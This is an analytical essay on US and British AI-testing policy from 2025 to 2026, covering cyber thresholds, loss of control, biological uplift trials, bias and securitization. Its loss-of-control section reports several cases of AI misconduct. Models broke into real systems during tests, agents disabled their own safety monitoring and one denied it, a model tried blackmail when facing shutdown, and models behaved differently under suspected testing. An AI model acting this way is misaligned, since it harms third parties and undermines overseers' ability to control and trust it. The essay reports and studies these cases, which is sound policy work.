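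By June 2026, when Trump canceled the old instructions, the deadlines for many of them had passed, and agencies had either carried them out or missed them. *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists deadlines ranging from 180 to 540 days, the last of which passed in April 2026. One was for a roadmap for classified biological tests. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on an offensive weapon, because an international treaty bans biological weapons.

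The end of the ongoing duties was a greater loss. The Department of Homeland Security no longer had to keep advising on which biological and chemical tests were feasible and what the results meant. Agencies that built powerful public models from biological data no longer had to follow the institute's safety guidance where feasible. The institute's role as the main contact for AI companies now depended on Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan, neither of which has the force of a presidential directive.

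Nuclear testing probably depended least on NSM-25, because the Energy Department controls nuclear secrets by law and NSPM-11 leaves agencies' legal powers unchanged. Chemical and biological testing was less secure, since it relied on several agencies cooperating under instructions that no longer existed. That work continued, as DualChem's release in October shows, but officials could now drop it without breaking any public order from the president.

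### The case for a cyber-only threshold

Three days before he rescinded NSM-25, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which only a model's cyber abilities can trigger the new review. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called this focus "understandable" but wanted the threshold to also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and AI that speeds up AI research. He warned that otherwise the government might not see other dangers until they had materialized (Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*).

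There are good reasons to begin with cyber. Mythos Preview had just found flaws in real software, while the evidence on weapons was still mostly test scores. Cyber tests are also easier to judge, because a break-in either works or fails and testers can try it safely on practice machines, whereas they can't make a pathogen to check a model's advice about it. The agencies Trump chose, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, also know much more about computers than about biology.

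The review also suits cyber risk because defenders can use the extra time. If a power company gets a model a month before the public, it can find and fix some of its own weaknesses. A hospital can't do anything comparable about a new pathogen in a month. Early access to a model with dangerous biological knowledge would mainly help its developer, who could strengthen the safeguards before release. It might also help the people who maintain DNA-screening tools, who could test those tools against sequences the model designs.

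That is still a reason to test models, especially those whose weights the developer plans to publish. A cyber threshold would probably catch many models that are also strong in biology, because the most capable general-purpose models tend to be good at both. Once officials had access to these models, they could test for other dangers, although the order does not call for this. The threshold would be much less likely to catch a specialized model like Evo 2, which has no obvious use in hacking.

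A large developer worried about its model's chemistry or biology results can still take them to the institute under its testing agreement. The omission of CBRN from the threshold matters most for developers without an agreement, including the universities and small companies that build biological models. Because the review is voluntary, adding CBRN would bring in only developers willing to take part. But they would at least know which results the government wanted to hear about, and the Energy Department and health agencies would have a reason to be involved.

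## Loss of human control, the third capability in the 2023 definition

Biden's 2023 definition of a dangerous model listed loss of human control alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and NSM-25 told the institute to test for autonomous malicious behavior as well as for help with attacks. Lutnick left loss of control out of the institute's priorities in June 2025, so the Trump administration did not simply keep whatever came under national security.

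### How far it disappeared

The instruction in NSM-25 stood for another year, but there is little public evidence that anyone acted on it. None of the institute's published evaluations of Chinese models reports a test of whether a model tries to evade the people running it. The institute may have run such tests privately on American models.

Lawmakers were meanwhile paying more attention to loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, pointed out that California's SB 53, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all address it.

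The institute continued some related work under the heading of security, and early in 2026 it asked for advice on securing AI agents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposed a system for overseeing agents while they run, intervening when necessary and reporting incidents, which is much the same as what someone worried about losing control of AI would ask for.

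The usual argument for this work, though, was that poor control is a problem mainly because it keeps people from using AI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, wrote that many agencies were putting off using agents because their autonomy makes them "hard to control". It cited the testing institute's view that security concerns were impeding adoption in government.

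### Control as a quality of the government's own tools

The Action Plan had made the same argument in July 2025. Its passage on interpretability and control research begins by noting that people poorly understand how frontier models work inside. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the White House justified the research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in high-stakes national security work.

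The White House put this passage in the plan's part on speeding up innovation. The tests for weapons and cyber risks came much later, in the part on international diplomacy and security. So the plan treated control as a research problem to solve, while it treated weapons as a danger to test for.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed two of the recommendations: a technology program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a place for the subject in the national plan for AI research. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* placed the call for this research "at the heart" of Trump's plan, which overstates its prominence, since it was one of more than a hundred items. Insurance Journal (2025), by contrast, published a complaint that the plan ignored how much harder superintelligent systems would be to understand.

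In NSPM-11, Trump turned the idea into a requirement. National-security agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defined the last two terms:

- *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action when needed.

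A researcher worried about AI escaping human control could use both definitions, but NSPM-11 covers different systems from Biden's 2023 definition. If an intelligence agency uses an agent to sort messages and the agent starts deleting files it should keep, the agency should be able to notice and stop it under NSPM-11. If an AI company's unreleased model escapes a test and gets into a hospital's computers, that requirement doesn't apply, because no national-security agency has adopted the model. Yet the second case is much closer to what Biden's definition described.

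The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" has a similar gap. It covers a system whose performance degrades or that loses or leaks data, including through malfunctions and attacks. It may not cover an agent that breaks into someone else's network to complete its task, because the agent's performance has not obviously degraded.

Trump was also concerned about *who* has control. He told agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That makes sense for a tool soldiers need in a war, but a developer's ability to switch off a misbehaving model is also a safeguard, which the government would have to provide itself for these systems. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the former NSA official Vinh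 Nguyen reads the standard as requiring AI to be "controllable when it drifts".

The two concerns overlap. Research that makes a military model easier to understand would probably help with public models too. Unless they grant a waiver, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, so a company that wants government business has a reason to build models it can control. But NSPM-11 does not require the company to show the government that its other models are safe.

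### The incidents of 2026

The danger from private models became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that a system using its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test of the system's hacking ability. The system found a security loophole and used it to get into Hugging Face's live systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and contained it, but OpenAI did not know its system was responsible until five days later, when it traced the attack to its own test.

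Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. In early August, Meta became the third major developer to report a break-in by one of its models. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model got unintended internet access during a cyber test because Irregular, an outside testing company, had set up the test incorrectly. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorized changes, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

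Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes a similar failure. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It called the behavior misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

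Concealment matters because Biden's definition was about models that evade control by deceiving people or hiding what they are doing. The Claude break-ins fit that definition imperfectly, since testers had asked for an attack and the model attacked the wrong target. A skeptic could reasonably call them accidents in badly built test environments.

Evidence from agents doing ordinary work is harder to explain this way. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October. A few days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent,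 but said it had no satisfying explanation.

The agent weakened the monitoring and then denied it, which comes very close to the 2023 wording. This shows that a deployed system can interfere with human oversight without being asked. It doesn't show that the agent planned to escape, and the known harm was small compared with the catastrophes people usually mean by loss of control.

### Whether federal policy names the problem

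No major AI policy the administration had published by early December 2026 listed loss of control among the dangers the government should test private models for. The words "control" and "controllable" appear in these policies, but they are used for other purposes.

| Federal text | What it calls for | AI systems concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick statement, June 2025 | Tests for "demonstrable risks", with no mention of control | Commercial models |
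| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Research on interpretability and control | Mainly AI for defense and other high-stakes uses |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | A voluntary review based on hacking ability | Private frontier models |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Systems that are steerable and controllable | AI adopted by national-security agencies |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal risk reviews, outside audits and board oversight | The signatories' own AI |

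Officials and companies mostly handled the summer's break-ins as cyber matters. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (quoted in Dragu, *Rogue AI Is the New Normal*, 2026). Trump's top technology adviser was closely monitoring developments (Rayos, *White House proposes AI safety measures following OpenAI ‘rogue’ event*, 2026). The White House's cybersecurity chiefs were in charge when it finished its testing framework in August, soon after the first disclosures (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). Semafor described the framework as a way to evaluate cybersecurity risks. The framework's text is secret and NSPM-11's annex is classified, so either could include something about control that outsiders don't know of.

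Treating a break-in by a model as a cyber problem is sensible up to a point, because the victim needs the same defenses as against a human intruder. Hugging Face contained the attack before OpenAI had recognized the intruder as its own system. A model also needs hacking skill to do this kind of damage, so a review triggered by that skill would probably catch many of the models most able to repeat the attack.

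But a test of hacking skill measures what a model *can* do when told to attack, not whether it will attack or ignore a limit without being told. Testing for that requires giving the model an ordinary task that would be easier if it did either, and watching whether it does. Two models with the same cyber score could behave very differently in that test. And an agent that turns off its own monitoring may need no unusual hacking skill, so a cyber threshold could miss it.

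The law has the same problem. Trump's June order told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer or employs agents to take data for a criminal purpose (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Both descriptions assume a human offender, but in the summer's cases the developers had meant to run a test.

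By October, the White House was presenting lawsuits as the way to keep AI safe without new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts warned US law might not cover agents acting on their own. Amos Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that Congress should first investigate "systemic failures", with a view to meaningful regulation.

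The accord of 29 September came closest to addressing the problem directly. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the companies wanted to give people confidence that "the technology works in the way that we intend", and mentioned strong internal controls and ways to detect problems (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). A company that took these measures seriously might have connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its own test sooner.

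However, the accord is a one-page voluntary pledge (Silva, 2026, *Superintelligence Accord*), and it leaves the checking to the companies, their boards and outside auditors. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. For weapons and cyber risks, by contrast, the government has at least asked to test the models itself.

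### Why it has had weaker standing

One explanation is that loss of control involves no human adversary. Lutnick could present a test for cyberattacks or chemical weapons as protection against China or terrorists, but no adversary is directing a model that escapes human oversight. This probably made the category harder to justify to the administration.

It can't be the whole explanation. Officials could have tested Chinese models for the same behavior, and a finding that a Chinese model deceives its users would have suited Lutnick. People in national security also worry about this risk even when no enemy is involved. Dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more in a survey described in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nearly half the respondents had worked for the Defense Department.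 The survey may have attracted people who were already worried, so it is weak evidence of what most officials think.

A better explanation for 2025 is that the evidence on loss of control was thin and hard to interpret. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) had argued that risks from human misuse may be easier to evaluate than risks from misaligned AI, which might prove intractable. In the best-known example, recounted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Anthropic reported in May 2025 that a model facing shutdown in a test had tried blackmail. Testers had invented the situation, so readers could disagree about what the result implied for real use.

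Some of the reassuring evidence was no firmer. The nonprofit METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied mainly on the argument that the model was too weak to do serious harm on its own, according to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. The model could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 2 hours and 40 minutes, well short of what it would need to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. That argument weakens as models improve, and it provides no information about how a stronger model would choose to behave.

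Models can also notice when they are being tested. *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) reports that an outside organization that evaluated one Claude model doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment for this reason. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, but in Anthropic's incidents, being told that they were in a simulation led models to attack real systems as if nothing were at stake.

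The third difficulty is political. Many people first heard about losing control of AI from those who wanted to slow its development. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause warned of digital minds that nobody could "understand, predict or reliably control". In 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks described a new campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Trump wanted to speed AI up and had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

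Supporters of control research had tried to separate it from the pause. In its advice to the White House before the Action Plan, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) paired keeping AI "under human control" with keeping the United States at the forefront. The administration accepted the argument that better control allows faster adoption, but did not take up the argument that poor control might be a reason to delay a release. OpenAI's position suggests that concern about loss of control need not be associated with slowing down. The company was not trying to stop AI development, yet in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* it asked for a federal framework that covers loss of control alongside cyber and CBRN threats.

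Several companies reported in 2026 that their models had crossed boundaries in real systems, so officials can no longer leave loss of control off the list because they doubt that this can happen. Trump signed the June order before those disclosures, but the later accord came about ten weeks after OpenAI's and still gave the government no new role in testing for loss of control. By comparison, Trump ordered a government review eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If lack of evidence had been the main obstacle, one would expect a stronger response by the time of the accord, so the association with slowing development probably mattered more than it first appeared.

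Despite these incidents, loss of control remains hard to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) objected that OpenAI's plan relied on metrics for loss of control that did not yet exist and would take years to build. An official who wanted to add loss of control to the June order would still have to decide what score should trigger a review.

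Testers would also need a different kind of access. The Tech Policy Press article is by someone who helped assemble a government evaluation team and now thinks the team should have worked inside and alongside the AI companies. The team had neither the money nor the access to do so. Testers can measure hacking skill on a model that a company lends them for a few weeks, but to learn whether agents are weakening their own monitoring, they would have to see how the company runs those agents day to day.

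## Measurable risks, partisan labels and the British comparison

Bipartisan support and rivalry with China each only partly explain why officials treated biological weapons so differently from discrimination. Officials may have kept testing for the risks that scientists could measure, or dropped the subjects that sounded like the other party's politics. Britain provides a partial check on both explanations because its Labour government made a similar change to its own testing institute in February 2025, almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American one.

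### Evidence on biological uplift

Lutnick told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and he seemed to respect the scientists who would test for them. According to Fortune (2025), he said at his confirmation hearing that NIST had "some of the greatest scientists in the world". If he meant "demonstrable" literally, the evidence that AI could help a novice make a pathogen should have been stronger in June 2025 than the evidence that AI discriminated.

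The public evidence on pathogens was mostly indirect. The leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical virology problems, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had also found in internal trials that its models gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons, but earlier studies of such help often had only eight to ten participants. Few studies had tested people doing hands-on laboratory work with a model's help, and those were very small or short.

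The largest public trial of that kind began on 26 June 2025, 23 days after Lutnick's statement. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

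Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to handle tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The only instructions they received were the goals and safety training, and they had to choose which chemicals to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know who had used a chatbot.

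The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true success rate with a chatbot could be anywhere from about a quarter lower to more than double.

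So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the main measure. Even if ten people in the chatbot group had finished instead of four, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The result is fairly good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a smaller one.

Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten of the 57 participants did all the written and multiple-choice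 work.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a similar effect on written plans. Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using the internet. That does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 54% of the AI group did.

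In these studies, AI helped novices much more on paper than at the laboratory bench. This is partly because the chatbots in Hong's trial often gave wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Another reason may be that novices had not learned to use the models well, since in Zhang's study the chatbots often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. Both trials used models now far behind the best ones, so neither gives a good estimate of the risk in late 2026.

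All of these results came out after Lutnick made his choice. He may have seen classified evidence or private results from companies, but the public evidence for biological uplift in June 2025 was suggestive at best. There was even less public evidence for chemical weapons, since DualChem did not appear until October 2026.

### Evidence on discrimination

NIST had itself measured discrimination, in a test of 189 facial recognition algorithms published in 2019. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The same year, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in Science on software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software used past medical spending to estimate how sick people were. Hospitals and insurers had spent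 less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

These studies, along with Smith's test of ChatGPT on varieties of English, make discrimination the better-demonstrated risk in the ordinary sense of the word. Researchers found it in products people were already using, but nobody had publicly shown that a chatbot had enabled a biological attack.

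The hospital and face-matching systems were not frontier models, as a defender of Lutnick's list could point out. But that is a reason to test frontier models for the same fault, and Smith had already found unequal treatment in a leading chatbot.

A better reply is that scientists can measure unequal treatment without agreeing on what counts as fair. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that several reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose a parole board uses software to flag prisoners who are likely to reoffend. For any group of prisoners,

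FPR = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of the group who will reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the software flags, PPV is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders it misses. If *p* differs between two groups, and the software is imperfect but has the same PPV and FNR for both, its FPR must differ between them.

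Suppose software predicts who will reoffend. In each of two groups, 80% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 30% of reoffenders. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second will reoffend, the software wrongly flags 17.5% of the non-reoffenders in the first group but only 4.4% in the second. Someone has to decide which of these rates should be equal across groups, and a standards agency may reasonably not want to make that decision.

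This problem does not affect every test. Few people would defend face-matching software that confuses Asian faces far more often than white ones. Weapons tests also require judgment, because somebody has to decide how much uplift is too much.

The strongest argument for testing biological risk is that an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. That severity justifies testing even on thin evidence, but it doesn't show that the risk is demonstrable. Severity doesn't fully explain Lutnick's list either, because the list omits loss of human control, which could also be catastrophic.

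### How bias and misinformation became partisan subjects

The political division between these risks was sharper than the evidence justified. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Vance (2025) said in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

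That line was broad enough to cover weapons tests, but his examples were about speech, privacy law and ideological bias. He complained about European rules on "so-called misinformation" and the cost of complying with European privacy law. He said stopping a predator from preying on a child online was quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as Black, and promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and never restrict free speech.

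Vance described security differently. He accused authoritarian governments of using stolen AI for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to protect American technology from "theft and misuse". Testing whether AI models can help with cyberattacks fits easily with that part of the speech, while testing for misinformation would have been among the things he was attacking.

Trump made the same division in his order on ideological bias, signed the same day as the Action Plan. In the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he called diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI". He defined it to include both discrimination on the basis of race or sex and concepts he treated as ideological, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A researcher who tests whether a chatbot treats Black users worse is therefore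 looking for discrimination, which the order condemns, while using concepts that it also condemns.

The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts and are ideologically neutral. Agencies must write these requirements into new contracts, and a vendor that loses a contract for breaking them pays to remove its system. The order mentions nuclear weapons once, in a complaint that a model said a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

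The administration was willing to judge whether a chatbot is politically neutral, which is at least as difficult as finding out whether it gives worse answers to some groups of people. It therefore seems unlikely that officials dropped bias because nobody can measure it.

Activists used similar labels. In March 2025 the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) asked NIST for messages between staff at the institute and members of its research consortium, using search terms including "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias". The request gave NIST managers a reason to avoid those words, whatever they thought of the research. There is no evidence that it changed any policy, and NIST had already sent out its revised consortium agreement in early March.

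The dispute also involved the institute itself. After Trump's election, people close to the incoming administration were "not all on board" with the industry's campaign to make the institute permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. "AI safety" had also become associated with Biden, but officials could call weapons tests national security instead, while they had no such alternative label for work on discrimination.

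Partisan labels explain the changes at NIST better than they explain policy across the government. In memo M-25-21, Trump's budget office kept binding rules against unlawful discrimination in agencies' use of AI. Those rules got far less public attention than a testing institute with "Safety" in its name, and that may have helped them survive.

### Britain's change of name

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the British AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It promised to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four priorities for early tests, which were whether AI could help people cause harm, how strong its safeguards were, whether humans could lose control of it, and how it affected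 society, including through privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

Labour took office in July 2024. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and that they were scientists, not politicians.

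The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and included Kyle's promise that its work "won't change". *AI Security Institute* (2025), his statement to Parliament ten days later, said the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. That contradicts the 2023 paper, which listed discrimination among the things to test. His claim fits the institute's 2024 joint tests with the Americans better, since none was specifically about discrimination. Kyle was probably giving up a promise to test for discrimination more than an existing program.

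Britain moved the subject of AI bias to another office without calling it an ideology. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government program that supports ways to reduce bias, and to his department's work helping organizations adopt AI responsibly.

This did not satisfy everyone. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies technology and society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, another research group, warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear AI for military use before it was ready. She wanted frontier models, which have security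 flaws of their own, to be tested by people independent of the companies that make them.

### What the British institute went on testing

The British version of "security" turned out to be much broader than the American one.

| Subject | British remit, 2023 | British institute after February 2025 | American institute after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Priority | Priority | Priority |
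| Discrimination | Priority | Moved to other programs | Not named |
| Loss of human control | Priority | Published tests | Not named |
| Persuasion and psychological effects | Priority | Published studies | Not named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime named | New criminal misuse team | Not named |
| Foreign models | Not singled out | Test models from any country | Look for backdoors and influence in adversaries' models |
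| Foreign regulation of AI | No role | No role | Oppose rules that burden American companies |

Kyle said in his Munich speech that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". The institute tested some of the abilities a model would need to escape control. The best model's success rate on 11 self-replication tasks, such as obtaining computing power and copying itself onto it, rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The tasks were simplified, and the models did worst on the later steps. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that a model had deliberately underperformed to hide its abilities, and found none.

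The American institute could have run similar tests under the heading of security. Such tests measure ability better than intention, but their existence weakens the argument that Lutnick left the subject out because nobody could test for it.

The British institute also kept studying effects on society. In a survey of 2,028 people, a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. In another study, people who used a chatbot to research political issues were no more misinformed afterward than those who searched the internet themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists research from 2026 on whether chatbots flatter their users and how much AI raises productivity at work. A security institute therefore still studied misinformation and employment, but no longer bias.

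The institute was also more open about its failures. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized attack. By then its American counterpart had stopped publishing most of its results.

### What the British case can show

In Britain, the Conservatives included bias in the institute's remit and Labour removed it, so a right-wing party's dislike of diversity programs cannot fully explain this kind of change. Kyle presented bias as a political question that scientists should not have to settle, and did not call research on it censorship. He also wanted people to trust AI enough to use it, so that the economy would grow. American officials may have had similar motives alongside their objections to "woke" AI.

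The comparison also suggests that a government can keep loss of control among the risks it tests for while still pursuing rapid adoption of AI. Kyle said that he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and that testing was not a barrier to selling products. He announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services on the same day he renamed the institute.

Britain is not an independent case, however. Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle's announcement struck "a very similar note" to Vance's speech. Both governments had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration on responsible AI. The speech is unlikely to have caused the change by itself, because the new name, the criminal misuse team and the deal with Anthropic probably took more than three days to arrange. But Kyle had known since November that Trump was returning to power, and he had good reasons to keep the British institute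 acceptable to Washington. The institute tested American companies' models, often with American colleagues, and depended on those companies for access.

Britain could also have influenced the United States. Lutnick renamed his institute after Britain had dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name and continued testing. Because the two governments work so closely together, their decisions are weaker evidence that the change would have happened anyway than two independent decisions would be.

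### Turning a subject into a security matter

Political scientists call what both governments did, or something close to it, "securitization". In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that a subject becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state, not simply because it is dangerous. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can justify emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Wæver thought governments should usually handle problems through normal politics, because security language tends to shut down debate and encourage secrecy.

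The theory fits US policy better in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025, Lutnick used security language to keep a small voluntary program, which was not really an emergency measure. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 fit the theory much better, and the secret testing framework is the kind of result Wæver warned about.

Critics think the theory gives too much weight to what leaders say. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that whether leaders succeed also depends on circumstances and on what the audience already believes. That would help explain why years of written warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks had less effect than Mythos Preview's list of real flaws. His argument also fits the "woke AI" order, in which Trump used the phrase "existential threat" but imposed only purchasing rules.

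Didier Bigo put more weight on the routine work of police, intelligence officers and other security professionals, who expand into new subjects without dramatic speech. The NSA's growing part in model testing looks like an example. His account can explain why the testers lost control of their work to security agencies even though officials still wanted the tests.

Another criticism, made by Lene Hansen in 2000, is that the theory overlooks people who cannot safely speak about what threatens them and people whose harms society treats as individual problems rather than threats to a whole group. Algorithmic discrimination can easily be treated as an individual problem. A tenant-screening program rejects one applicant at a time, and most applicants never learn how the software treated anyone else. Even if thousands of people are denied homes this way, any of them would find it difficult to present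 the software as a threat to the nation.
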